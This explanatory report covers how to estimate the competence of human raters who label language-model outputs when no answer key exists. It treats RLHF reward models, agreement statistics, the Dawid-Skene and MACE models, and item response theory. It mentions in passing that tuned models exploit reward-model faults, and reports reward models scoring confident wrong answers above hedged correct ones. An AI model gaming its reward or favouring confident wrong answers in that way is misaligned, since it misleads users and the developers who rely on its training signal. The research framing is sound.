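# Estimating annotator competence when human raters may confidently prefer wrong answers

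## What is rater competence, and why is it hard to measure without an answer key?

Rater competence is the probability that a person's judgment is correct on a stated kind of item. The raters in this report compare or label the output of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and an item is usually a question with two candidate answers. Developers train models on these judgments, so they want to know whose to trust. Statisticians faced the same problem long before chatbots. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) traces the methods back to psychometrics and marketing in the 1950s and to epidemiology in the 1970s, where one early model combined patient histories taken by several doctors into a consensus.

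In an example from *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2023), a user of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, asked why the file upload area on a web page was not working and pasted in the code. ChatGPT offered a few fixes for a different problem, such as how to set the file path and how to find the file on one's machine. The human answer was to give the upload field a proper id in the page's HTML. Suppose a rater who knows a little JavaScript sees the two side by side. The right answer is two lines long and opens with "I guess", while the wrong one has several well-ordered paragraphs and includes the phrase "this will certainly fix it". The rater finds the long answer thorough and confidently marks it as much better.

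That rater is invented, but the mistake is common enough. Kabir and colleagues had 12 programmers rate 56 pairs of answers, each with one from ChatGPT and one from Stack Overflow. The programmers mistook wrong answers for right ones 39% of the time, even though each of them copied code from at least one answer to test it. They preferred the human answer in about two thirds of cases, but when they preferred ChatGPT's, it contained errors 77% of the time. Seven of the twelve attributed their missed errors to ChatGPT's logical, easy-to-read explanations, and six to their own lack of expertise. The researchers found no significant link between expertise and missed errors, but with 12 people they could only have detected a large one. The study used the free 2023 version of ChatGPT, so its error rate is no guide to current models, though there is less reason to think that readers have changed since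 then.

### From a click to a trained model

Preference data are records of which of two responses to the same prompt a rater judged better. A developer samples two responses, shows them side by side and asks the rater to choose. Raters in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember their users, had five options: A much better, A slightly better, about the same, B slightly better and B much better. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, notes that rankings of several responses cost more to collect and that a score out of seven means different things to different raters. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Raters still need some knowledge of HTML, however, to choose between two answers about a file upload.

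The developer then fits a reward model, a model that predicts which response raters would prefer. It assigns every response a single number r, the reward, and the usual link between rewards and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has a 95% chance. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to every reward changes nothing, and comparison data can't determine the rewards' absolute level. Fitting the reward model means making the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible, by maximizing the sum of log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected) over all pairs.

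In the file upload case, suppose the half-trained reward model gives the correct answer 1.5 and the fluent one 0.5. The formula then gives the rater's actual choice, the fluent answer, a 27% chance. Training on that record raises the fluent answer's reward and lowers the correct one's. The formula has no term for whether an answer is correct or who rated it, so an expert's click changes the rewards as much as the same click from someone who is guessing.

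Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has three steps, according to Lambert's (2025) textbook of the same name: training a language model to follow instructions, collecting preference data and fitting a reward model to them, and tuning the language model so that its responses earn high reward. In the last step, the developer usually maximizes the average reward minus a penalty. The penalty is a constant times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the tuned model's response probabilities have moved from the starting model's. Without it, tuning tends to find responses that exploit the reward model's faults.

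RLHF is now only one part of how developers finish training a model. Lambert describes it alongside training on verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer to, say, a mathematics problem. Human judgment therefore matters most on tasks that no program can check, where it is also hard to check the raters.

### Accuracy, agreement, consistency and confidence

Competence is defined for "a stated kind of item" because the same person may be right 95% of the time about grammar and 55% of the time about browser security, and an average of the two would not describe their performance on either. Accuracy is the share of a rater's judgments that are correct. On a large enough sample of one kind of item, it converges on competence, but computing it requires an answer key. Three other quantities are popular largely because they need no key, and people routinely treat them as if they were accuracy.

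Agreement is how often two raters give the same answer. Because two people who guess will sometimes match, researchers usually correct for chance by subtracting the agreement rate expected by chance, C, from the observed rate, A, and dividing by 1 − C. The resulting coefficient is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Researchers commonly have two or more raters label a sample, check that the coefficient is high, and then let single raters label the rest. Passonneau and Carpenter argue that a high coefficient is neither necessary nor sufficient for correct labels.

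Accurate raters can still have a low chance-corrected agreement coefficient. Suppose a task has two categories and 95% of the items belong to one of them. Chance agreement is then 0.905, and Passonneau and Carpenter calculate that two raters who are each 90% accurate get a coefficient of −0.053, slightly worse than chance. Their calculation uses 90% as the rate at which the two raters agree. If the raters err independently, they agree on 82% of the items and put fewer than 95% in the common category. The coefficient is then about 0.25, which is still low enough to make two good raters look bad.

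Agreement is not sufficient to show competence, because two raters who always give the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question agree perfectly. In ordinary work, raters also agree on some wrong answers. Two independent raters who are each 80% accurate do so on 4% of items (0.2 × 0.2), and the rate rises when the items are misleading. One of the two authors had helped build a collection of texts with the names marked, where several raters missed the same hard-to-spot names and each shared miss counted as agreement.

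Consistency is how often a rater makes the same choice when shown the same pair again later. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants returned after three days and favored the same side as before in 68% of 75 comparisons, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Sometimes a rater has hardly any judgment to repeat. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that one rater scored an identical exchange of greetings, "Hello" and a friendly reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

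On questions of fact, low consistency is evidence of low accuracy, because a rater who gives both answers to the same question must be wrong once. High consistency is much weaker evidence of high accuracy, since a rater with a firm false belief about file uploads will repeat the same error for years. Ghafouri and colleagues add a subtler case, in which a rater reads "helpful" as "informative" when the developer meant something else. This rater passes every repeat test despite judging the wrong quality.

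Raters can also be consistent with themselves but disagree with each other. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters judged how similar pairs of model responses were. Their answers were highly stable when they saw the same pair again in reverse order, but chance-corrected agreement between raters was only 0.33 on similarity of meaning, compared with 0.61 on similarity of form. The raters seem to have held settled but different views.

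Confidence is how sure the rater feels. The "much better" button measures it only roughly, because it also reflects how large a difference the rater sees between the answers. In the memory study, raters made the same choice again three days later for 34 of 46 "much better" choices and 17 of 29 "slightly better" ones. With so few repeats, the difference could be due to chance, and a rater can also repeat a wrong choice.

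A rater's confidence can come from how an answer is worded rather than from knowledge. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) showed 25 people obscure questions about capital cities and only the opening words of a chatbot's reply. When the reply opened with a plain "The answer is", people chose to rely on it nearly 90% of the time, as often as when it claimed certainty. When it opened with a hedge such as "I'm not sure, maybe", they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time. In the preference datasets they examined, Zhou and colleagues found that raters chose hedged texts 8 to 9% less often than unhedged ones. This effect is small and does not decide every case. The survey by Liu and colleagues reproduces a comparison in which the rater preferred a correct but heavily qualified answer about South Africa's president to a wrong name given without qualification.

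Reward models show the same bias more strongly. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to the start of answers and had five reward models score them. All five scored direct wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. Their accuracy at picking the correct answer fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer was hedged. Raters are not the only source of reward models' biases, so this result doesn't show that raters caused this one. Still, the hedged, correct answer about the file upload is at a disadvantage with both raters and reward models.

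### Random error, systematic error and taste

*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites noise rates above 20% in many preference datasets. "Noise" here covers at least three things that need different remedies.

Random error is a slip that could as easily have gone the other way. Ghafouri and colleagues report a rater who scored a chatbot's reply 1 and, another time, scored the identical reply 47. The reply repeated the user's prompt word for word, so 1 was about right, and the rater probably hadn't read the reply before giving it 47. Collecting more labels reduces the effect of such errors. If raters are right 80% of the time and err independently, a majority vote of five is right 94% of the time.

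Systematic errors recur on the same kind of item. Raters who know little HTML will tend to favor the polished answer about the file upload, and they will do it again on the next such question. If each rater has only a 30% chance of choosing correctly, a majority of five is right 16% of the time and a majority of 25 less than 2% of the time, so collecting more labels makes the wrong answer more likely to win. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback for text generation, notes that raters may all agree and all be wrong, either because they share a bias in reasoning or because vague instructions led them to judge a slightly different task. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that working conditions shift a rater's state during a session, and the labels with it, so the cause need not be a lasting trait of the person.

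Differences of taste are not errors. Participants in the memory study compared pairs of answers to their own past questions, one written with access to their personal details and one without. Under ordinary instructions, they preferred the personalized answer 39% of the time and the plain one 42% of the time, and rated the two about the same in the remaining cases. Someone who prefers that the chatbot not mention their job isn't making a mistake, so competence has no meaning for such an item.

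Telling the three apart from the data is harder than defining them. Inconsistency looks like random error, but Ghafouri and colleagues found that it leaned one way: in a dataset of harm ratings, the less consistent half of the raters scored prompts about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale than the more consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. (Which verdict was the right one, the ratings cannot settle.)

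Taste and error are also hard to separate in a single choice. A programmer who picks the wrong answer about the file upload may have believed it, or may have noticed the fault and still liked the friendlier explanation. Liu, Wang and colleagues assume that a rater either considers an item carefully, in which case the label is a random draw from the whole population's preferences, or flips a coin. This is a sensible model of taste, but for questions of fact it leaves out the rater in the opening case, because it doesn't allow a rater to be careful and still be wrong.

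### The circle

Without an answer key, a developer must rely on raters for the correct answers, but needs correct answers to know which raters to trust. Suppose three raters answer a hundred yes-or-no questions. Ann and Ben give the same answer every time, and Cara always gives the opposite one. The votes would be identical whether Ann and Ben were always right or Cara was, and adding another thousand questions would not help.

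Without an answer key, companies bring in experts to check raters' work. But Passonneau and Carpenter point out in a footnote that relying on one trustworthy rater leaves open how anyone can establish that the rater is trustworthy. Preference data add a further problem, which Liu and colleagues stress in their monitoring study. A rater who disagrees with an expert about which answer is better may be careless or may simply have different preferences, so each expert check provides less information than it would on a task with one right answer.

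Three classical methods estimate rater competence without a full answer key. The Dawid-Skene model estimates the true answers and each rater's error rates together, based on who disagrees with whom across many items. Item response theory, developed for educational testing, assigns each item a difficulty and each rater an ability, so an error on a hard item counts differently from an error on an easy one. Gold questions are items with known answers that the requester hides among the others, assuming that a rater does about as well on the rest.

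## How does the Dawid-Skene model infer error rates from disagreement?

Dawid and Skene's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979) presents an early model for merging several doctors' histories of the same patient. Much of a patient record is open to error, because a patient may describe a symptom differently to two clinicians, or one clinician may habitually write down milder answers than another. No "true" response is available, but when several clinicians question the same patients, conflicts between their records provide information, over many patients, about who errs and how.

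### The model

In the Dawid-Skene model, the class prior π_k is the share of items whose true answer is k. Each rater j has a confusion matrix, whose entry θ_j(k, l) is the probability that the rater answers l when the true answer is k. For example, if raters judge whether a chatbot's answer to a programming question works, one rater might accept 95% of the working answers but also 40% of the broken ones. This rater's matrix has the rows (0.95, 0.05) for working answers and (0.40, 0.60) for broken ones. A perfect rater's rows are (1, 0) and (0, 1).

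Dawid and Skene also assume conditional independence: once the true answer is fixed, one rater's error says nothing about another's. Two raters who each accept 40% of broken answers should then both accept the same broken answer 16% of the time. (A fluent wrong answer that misleads most raters at once violates this assumption.) Independence allows the probabilities to be multiplied. If y_ij is rater j's answer on item i, the probability of all the answers on that item is

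P(answers on item i) = Σ_k π_k × Π_j θ_j(k, y_ij).

The sum runs over the possible true answers, since the true one is unknown, and the product runs over the raters who labeled the item. Multiplying this quantity across all items gives the likelihood, which is the probability of the whole dataset under a given prior and set of matrices. Fitting the model means finding the prior and matrices that maximize the likelihood.

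The expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm starts from a guess at the true answers and uses it to estimate the confusion matrices by counting. It then uses those matrices to estimate the probable true answers with Bayes' rule, and continues alternating between the two calculations.

The E-step computes the probability q_i(k) that the true answer to item i is k, given the current matrices:

q_i(k) = π_k × Π_j θ_j(k, y_ij) / Σ_m [π_m × Π_j θ_j(m, y_ij)].

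The M-step then re-estimates the prior and the matrices by counting, with each item split between the possible answers according to those probabilities:

π_k = (1/N) × Σ_i q_i(k), where N is the number of items;

θ_j(k, l) = (sum of q_i(k) over the items that rater j labeled l) / (sum of q_i(k) over all items that rater j labeled).

An item that is 94% likely to be a working answer counts as 0.94 of a working answer and 0.06 of a broken one. Dawid and Skene describe the procedure as "slow but sure", but it is sure only in the sense that each round raises the likelihood or leaves it unchanged. Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010) point out in *Learning From Crowds* that the rounds may end at a local maximum, a solution that no small change improves even though a quite different one would fit better.

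### Three accuracies from three agreement rates

The algorithm appears to grade raters against its own guesses, so it isn't obvious from the formulas why it should work. A simpler case shows where the information comes from. Three raters answer questions with two possible answers, equally common, and each rater has a single accuracy p that applies to both answers. The true accuracies are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, but the developer sees only how often each pair of raters agrees.

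Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so raters 1 and 2 agree on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 of the items. Raters 1 and 3 agree on 0.66, and raters 2 and 3 on 0.62.

The algebra is easier with c = 2p − 1, which is 1 for a perfect rater, 0 for someone who guesses and −1 for someone who is always wrong. Bonald and Combes (2016), in *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing*, build their method on the fact that the c values of two independent raters multiply to twice their agreement rate minus 1. The agreement rates therefore give

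c_1 × c_2 = 0.48, c_1 × c_3 = 0.32, c_2 × c_3 = 0.24.

Multiplying the two products that contain c_1 and dividing by the one that doesn't leaves c_1 squared:

c_1² = (0.48 × 0.32) / 0.24 = 0.64.

So c_1 is 0.8 and rater 1's accuracy is 0.9. The same calculation gives 0.36 for the square of c_2 and 0.16 for the square of c_3, so the other two raters' accuracies are 0.8 and 0.7. The developer has recovered all three accuracies without an answer key.

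Two raters are too few to determine each rater's accuracy. An agreement rate of 0.74 is consistent with accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8, but also with 0.98 and 0.75. A third rater adds one unknown accuracy and two new agreement rates, which makes the problem solvable.

Given the accuracies, one E-step gives the probability of each answer to an item. Suppose raters 1 and 2 vote for answer 1 and rater 3 votes for answer 0. If the true answer is 1, the probability of these votes is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.216. If it is 0, the probability is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.014. With an even prior, the probability that the answer is 1 is 0.216 / 0.230, or about 0.94.

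The same calculation is equivalent to a weighted vote in which a rater with accuracy p has weight ln(p / (1 − p)). Bonald and Combes prove that no other rule makes fewer errors when the accuracies are known. The weights here are 2.20, 1.39 and 0.85. Raters 2 and 3 have a combined weight of 2.23, enough to outvote rater 1, so the weighted vote always matches the majority's answer. If the accuracies were 0.95, 0.7 and 0.7, rater 1 would outweigh the other two combined. The weighted vote would then always follow rater 1 and be right 95% of the time, compared with 89% for the majority vote.

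### The second solution

The value c_1² = 0.64 is consistent with both c_1 = 0.8 and c_1 = −0.8. If one sign changes, the others must also change to keep the products positive. The alternative solution therefore gives the raters accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and reverses every inferred answer. It predicts the same agreement rates (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 is again 0.74) and the same votes.

Reversing all inferred answers and all competences together fits the data equally well, which is called the label-flip symmetry. In the extreme case, where Ann and Ben always agreed and Cara always voted the opposite way, their c values are either 1, 1 and −1 or −1, −1 and 1. The ambiguity grows with more than two possible answers, because any renaming of the answers leaves the likelihood unchanged if the matrices are relabeled to match.

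A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it uniquely. Bonald and Combes show that the raters' accuracies are identifiable under two conditions: at least three raters do better or worse than guessing, and the c values of all raters add up to more than zero. The votes can give evidence for the first condition but not for the second, which the developer has to assume.

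In practice, the assumption enters through the starting guess. Raykar and colleagues start EM from the majority vote, as do many others. With the three raters above and a very large number of items, the first round compares each rater with the majority and estimates their accuracies at 0.89, 0.85 and 0.77. Raters 2 and 3 look better than they are because their own votes help to form the majority. The next round gives 0.88, 0.82 and 0.72, and later rounds approach 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Starting from the opposite of the majority vote makes each estimate one minus its value above, so EM converges to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. If every rater starts at 0.5, all the E-step probabilities are 0.5 and the estimates never change.

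*Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues, 2026) also starts from the majority vote, for a related family of models, and argues that this virtually eliminates the risk of a reversed solution. It argues that a flip would probably need more than half of the labels to be wrong, and that such labels would be uninformative anyway. But mostly wrong labels can be informative. Raters who are right 10% of the time supply as much information as raters who are right 90% of the time, provided we know which group they belong to. Starting from the majority vote assumes that the majority is right, so when most raters prefer the wrong answer, EM starts near the reversed solution and nothing moves it away.

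### What the data must contain

The three-rater formula uses all three agreement rates, so each pair of raters must have labeled some items in common, though the pairs need not share the same items. If Ann overlaps with Ben, and Ben with Cara, but Ann never with Cara, the agreement rate between Ann and Cara can't be calculated. Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues (2019), in *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences*, extend the pairwise approach to full confusion matrices. They find that raters can skip most items as long as they overlap with enough others and, for each possible answer, at least one of those others rarely gives it wrongly. Since a developer usually can't tell in advance who that is, the paper suggests assigning work so that every pair of raters shares some items.

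If each rater labels a random tenth of the items, a given pair shares only about one item in a hundred. In Bonald and Combes's analysis, halving the error in the estimated accuracies takes about four times as many items. Rater quality matters more. If everyone's accuracy falls from 70% to 60%, c halves from 0.4 to 0.2, and their guarantee requires about sixteen times as many items for the same precision. The method therefore needs the most data on tasks where raters are barely better than chance.

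Having few labels per rater also limits how precisely the model can estimate error rates. In one dataset that Wullschleger and colleagues use, 164 raters gave an average of 34 labels each, with a standard deviation of 79, so many must have given far fewer. Even with a full answer key, an accuracy of 84% estimated from 34 labels would have a margin of error of about 12 points, and without a key the estimate can only be worse.

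The problem also gets harder as the number of possible answers grows. With M raters and K answers, the model has M × K × (K − 1) free entries in the matrices and K − 1 in the prior. Three raters on a yes-or-no task have seven unknowns, and their eight possible voting patterns supply exactly seven independent frequencies. For 44 raters who sort music into ten genres, the model has 3,969 unknowns. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) concludes that the number of labels must grow at least in proportion to M × K².

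### Sensitivity, specificity and spam

Most later versions of the model change how it represents each rater's error rates. Raykar and colleagues wanted to train a program to recognize cancer in medical images. A biopsy would give the true answer, but it is expensive and invasive, so they relied on the opinions of several radiologists. Their version describes each radiologist by sensitivity, the probability of marking a real cancer as cancer, and specificity, the probability of marking healthy tissue as healthy. For a yes-or-no question, these two probabilities are equivalent to the confusion matrix. They added an image classifier, trained inside the EM loop, whose prediction for each image replaces the fixed prior π_k. They also let the developer enter prior beliefs about individual raters, for instance that one senior radiologist deserves more trust.

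In footnotes, they concede that two of their assumptions are not entirely true. Some radiologists are better at certain kinds of lesion, which a single sensitivity per radiologist doesn't capture. And nearly all radiologists recognize an advanced cancer, so their answers are correlated even among real cancers. Here the answers are correlated because some cancers are easy to recognize, but items that mislead many raters in the same way would also correlate their answers.

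Raykar and Yu (2012), in *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, use sensitivity and specificity to single out raters whose answers are worthless. They define a spammer as someone whose answer doesn't depend on the truth, and give each rater the score

(sensitivity + specificity − 1)².

The score is 0 for a spammer and 1 for a perfect rater. A spammer can still have high accuracy. If 95% of the images are healthy, a rater who calls every image healthy is 95% accurate but has a sensitivity of 0, a specificity of 1 and a score of 0. The rater who accepted 95% of the working programming answers and 40% of the broken ones scores 0.30.

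A rater who is always wrong also scores 1, because a developer who knows this can reverse the rater's answers. When sensitivity and specificity are equal, the score equals c², which was calculated above from the three agreement rates. In that simple case, the votes determine how informative each rater is, but not the sign of c.

Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013) designed MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation) for online workers who click quickly to maximize their pay. The model, described in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, treats error more simply than Dawid-Skene does. It assumes that on each item a rater either tries or spams, with a probability specific to that rater. A rater who tries gives the true answer, while one who spams draws an answer from a personal distribution that doesn't depend on the item, such as always choosing the first option. Hovy and colleagues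 run EM from 100 random starting points and keep the solution with the highest likelihood.

On a yes-or-no task, the probability of trying equals sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. Because a probability can't be negative, MACE has no reversed solution. But under MACE, anyone who tries gets the answer right, which Hovy and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. A careful programmer who believes the fluent answer about the file upload would count as spamming on that item.

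Hovy and colleagues found that MACE's trust estimates correlated strongly with raters' true accuracy on three language tasks that experts had also labeled. The correlations were 0.90 to 0.91 with the better of two fitting methods, compared with 0.73 to 0.81 for a rater's raw agreement with the others and 0.13 to 0.80 for chance-corrected agreement. Chance-corrected agreement had its lowest correlation on a task where nearly everyone was right and nearly all the answers were the same, conditions under which it is known to be misleading.

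### Gains over a majority vote

Wullschleger and colleagues compared the methods on six sets of human labels with expert-confirmed answers. They gave each method only the raters' labels, then scored its inferred answers against the expert-confirmed ones. The tasks were naming the genre of a music clip (MusicGenres), identifying animals that resemble other species (Dopanim), judging whether a film review is positive (SentimentPolarity), deciding whether one sentence follows from another (RTE) and classifying small photographs (CIFAR10H and CIFAR10N). The scores are F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of assigned labels that are right with the share of true cases the method finds.

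| Dataset | Labels per item | Spread of rater accuracy (standard deviation, points) | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MusicGenres | 4.2 | 24.4 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| SentimentPolarity | 5.6 | 17.2 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Dopanim | 5.0 | 14.6 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| RTE | 10.0 | 12.4 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| CIFAR10N | 3.0 | 6.2 | 0.912 | 0.908 | 0.911 |
| CIFAR10H | 51.4 | 5.7 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

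Dawid-Skene clearly beat the majority vote on the first three datasets. The difference on RTE could be due to chance, there was no difference on CIFAR10H, and Dawid-Skene was slightly but measurably worse on CIFAR10N. The gains roughly follow the spread in rater accuracy, which makes sense because weighting raters differently can only help if they differ. Six datasets are too few to prove the pattern, and the number of labels per item also varies between them.

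The type of error also matters. On Dopanim, raters confuse particular pairs of look-alike species, which a full confusion matrix can represent and MACE can't. Its 20 raters also gave about 2,600 labels each, enough to fit matrices for its 15 species. MusicGenres had only about 2,650 labels for the 3,969 unknowns, yet Dawid-Skene still improved the answers. Many entries in those matrices must be little better than guesses, so good inferred answers don't prove that the estimates for each rater are good.

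*The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift* (Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues, 2025) reports much worse accuracy for Dawid-Skene on what appear to be the same music and film labels. Dawid-Skene scored 0.10 on music and 0.50 on film, about what guessing would give, and MACE scored just as badly. A flipped solution would have scored near 0.1 on the film reviews, not 0.5, so a software fault seems more likely than a defect in both models.

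Simulation allows a cleaner comparison because the researcher sets the raters' abilities. Beskorovainyi (2026), in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories*, simulated 12 raters: five experts with accuracies of 85 to 97%, five mediocre raters at 58 to 72% and two at 35 to 50%. Each of 1,500 yes-or-no items received three, five or seven votes. Dawid-Skene recovered the true answers 6 to 7 percentage points more often than the majority vote, and 3.0 to 3.5 points more often when the two worst raters were left out. A simpler scheme barely helped. It raised a rater's weight slightly after each agreement with the consensus and lowered it slightly after each disagreement. The weights were capped, and both experts and mediocre raters drifted up to the cap. The simulation made the votes independent, so these gains were measured under conditions that suit Dawid-Skene.

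Purificato and colleagues' theorems are more useful than their real-data scores because they give the conditions under which no method can beat a majority vote. For an odd number of equally reliable raters on a yes-or-no task, this is true exactly when each answer's share of the items is larger than the raters' error rate. If both answers are equally common, any raters who beat chance meet this condition. Raters who are 70% accurate meet it as long as the rarer answer makes up more than 30% of the items.

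Below that point, the prior against the rare answer outweighs a narrow majority for it. Suppose the rare answer is correct for 20% of items and three such raters split two to one in its favor. The odds that it is correct are (0.7 / 0.3) × (0.2 / 0.8), or about 0.58 to 1, so the common answer is still more likely to be correct. In a simulation with these numbers, the majority vote was right on 78.6% of the items, and a method given the true error rates and class shares was right on 84.1%. Dawid-Skene, which estimated them from the votes, was right on 80.2%.

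## What does item response theory add when some items are harder?

A confusion matrix gives a rater the same error rates on every item with the same true answer. If a programmer accepts 40% of broken answers, the Dawid-Skene model sets the chance of acceptance at 40% both for an answer with an obvious typing error and for the fluent wrong answer about the file upload. Item response theory, which educational testers have developed since the 1960s, gives each question its own difficulty, so the chance of a correct answer depends on both the person and the question.

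### Ability, difficulty, discrimination and guessing

The one-parameter model, or Rasch model, has one number for each rater, the ability θ_j, and one for each item, the difficulty β_i:

P(rater j is correct on item i) = sigmoid(θ_j − β_i).

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a rater and an item in place of the two responses, so the rater's chance of being right depends only on the difference between the rater's ability and the item's difficulty. When the two are equal, the chance is 50%.

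Suppose a web developer has ability 2 and a beginner has ability 0, and both judge which of two answers to a JavaScript question works. On an easy item with difficulty −1, the developer is right 95% of the time and the beginner 73%. On a hard item with difficulty 1, the figures are 73% and 27%. The beginner would do better on the hard item by tossing a coin. Accuracy below 50% is normal in an exam with written answers, because people who can't solve a problem usually get it wrong. With only two options, it means something about the item leads beginners to choose the wrong one.

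The two-parameter model adds a discrimination α_i for each item:

P(correct) = sigmoid(α_i × (θ_j − β_i)).

An item's discrimination, α_i, is how sharply it separates able raters from weak ones. The chance of a correct answer, plotted against ability, forms an S-shaped curve whose slope is α_i / 4 where ability equals difficulty. If the hard item has a discrimination of 2, the developer is right 88% of the time and the beginner 12%. With a discrimination of 0.5, they are right 62% and 38% of the time. With a discrimination of zero, everyone has a 50% chance of being right, so the item provides no information about ability.

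The three-parameter model adds a guessing floor c_i, the chance that someone with very low ability still gets the item right:

P(correct) = c_i + (1 − c_i) × sigmoid(α_i × (θ_j − β_i)).

The natural floor for a choice between two answers is 0.5. With that floor and a discrimination of 1, the developer is right on 87% of such hard items and the beginner on 63%. But a floor of 0.5 rules out items on which raters do worse than chance, as they can when they believe the fluent, wrong answer about the file upload rather than guessing.

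### Fitting the models without an answer key

An examiner has an answer key and can mark every response before fitting a model. *A Model for Imbalanced Label Aggregation* (Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues, 2026) points out that with crowd labels, nobody can observe whether a response is correct, because the correct answers are what the developer wants to find out.

Wullschleger and colleagues handle this much as Dawid and Skene did, starting with the majority vote as the provisional answers. A trait step fits the abilities, difficulties and other traits to the current answers, and a label step then updates the answers from those traits. They repeat both steps 10,000 times.

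In the label step, each vote has the weight ln(p / (1 − p)), as in the weighted vote described earlier. Under the one-parameter model, this weight is θ_j − β_i, so the same rater's vote counts for less on harder items. Suppose the developer votes for answer 1 and two beginners vote for answer 0. On a very easy item with difficulty −3, the developer's weight is 5 and the beginners' combined weight is 6, so the beginners win. At difficulty −1, the weights are 3 and 2, so the developer wins. At difficulty 1, each beginner has a weight of −1, so their votes count as evidence against the answer they chose, and the probability of answer 1 is 95%.

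This works only if the difficulty is known, but the fit has to estimate it from the same few votes. Wullschleger and colleagues initialize each item's difficulty from the variance of its votes, so an item with a split vote starts as hard and an item with a unanimous vote starts as easy. That is sensible for ambiguous items, but if all the raters choose the same wrong answer, the item starts as easy, with the wrong answer treated as correct.

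### Hard as a blurred photograph, hard as a trick question

In 2009, Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, introduced GLAD (Generative model of Labels, Abilities, and Difficulties), which they designed to work without a key. GLAD multiplies ability by easiness instead of subtracting difficulty from ability:

P(correct) = sigmoid(a_j × b_i).

Here a_j is the rater's ability and b_i is a positive number that is larger for easier items. As an item gets harder, b_i approaches zero, so the product a_j b_i does too, and everyone's accuracy approaches one half. In the one-parameter model, it approaches zero instead. The table compares the two models. GLAD measures ability on a different scale, so the developer has ability 3 and the beginner 1, which keeps each rater's accuracy on the easy item the same as before.

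| Item | Developer, one-parameter | Beginner, one-parameter | Developer, GLAD | Beginner, GLAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (β = −1; b = 1) | 95% | 73% | 95% | 73% |
| Hard (β = 1; b = 1/3) | 73% | 27% | 73% | 58% |
| Very hard (β = 3; b = 0.1) | 27% | 5% | 57% | 52% |
| Limit of extreme difficulty | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% |

In GLAD, a very hard item is like a photograph so blurred that even an expert has to guess. GLAD can't represent a misleading item, one on which most raters choose the wrong answer, unless most of the raters have negative ability. Whitehill and colleagues call such raters adversarial and note that their errors could come from malice or from a consistent misunderstanding. But a negative ability applies to all of a rater's items and lowers accuracy most on the easiest ones, so it can't describe a competent developer who falls for one kind of mistake.

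*How To Grade a Test Without Knowing the Answers* (Bachrach, Minka and colleagues, 2012) also rules out misleading items. In its model, ability minus difficulty determines the probability that a person knows the answer. Anyone who doesn't know picks an option at random, so accuracy on very hard items approaches chance but does not fall below it.

The one-parameter model can describe a misleading item but will rarely identify one without an answer key. Suppose ten raters all have ability 1.5, which makes them 82% accurate on an item of difficulty 0. Nine choose the fluent answer about the file upload, and one chooses the correct answer. If the lone rater is right, a difficulty of 3.7 gives each rater a 10% chance of being correct. If the nine are right, a difficulty of −0.7 gives each rater a 90% chance. The votes are equally probable in both cases. This ambiguity is stronger than the label-flip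 symmetry because a single item can flip while the rest stay the same.

The prior on difficulty then determines which explanation is more probable. If difficulties are assumed to follow a standard normal distribution, as is common, 3.7 is an extreme value and −0.7 an ordinary one. Averaged over all possible difficulties, the explanation in which the nine are right is about 50 times as probable. That explanation is usually right, but for the file upload question it leads the model to mark the wrong answer as correct, classify the item as fairly easy and lower its estimate of the competence of the one rater who answered correctly.

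### When abler raters do worse

Differences in ability can break the tie. In the table, the developer is right on 27% of very hard items and the beginner on 5%. If we score them against the popular wrong answer instead, the developer appears to be right 73% of the time and the beginner 95%. Abler raters doing worse on an item is called negative discrimination, because α_i must be below zero to fit it. For two-option items, the link with a wrong key is exact:

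1 − sigmoid(α × (θ − β)) = sigmoid(−α × (θ − β)).

Scoring an item against the wrong answer reverses the sign of its discrimination and changes nothing else.

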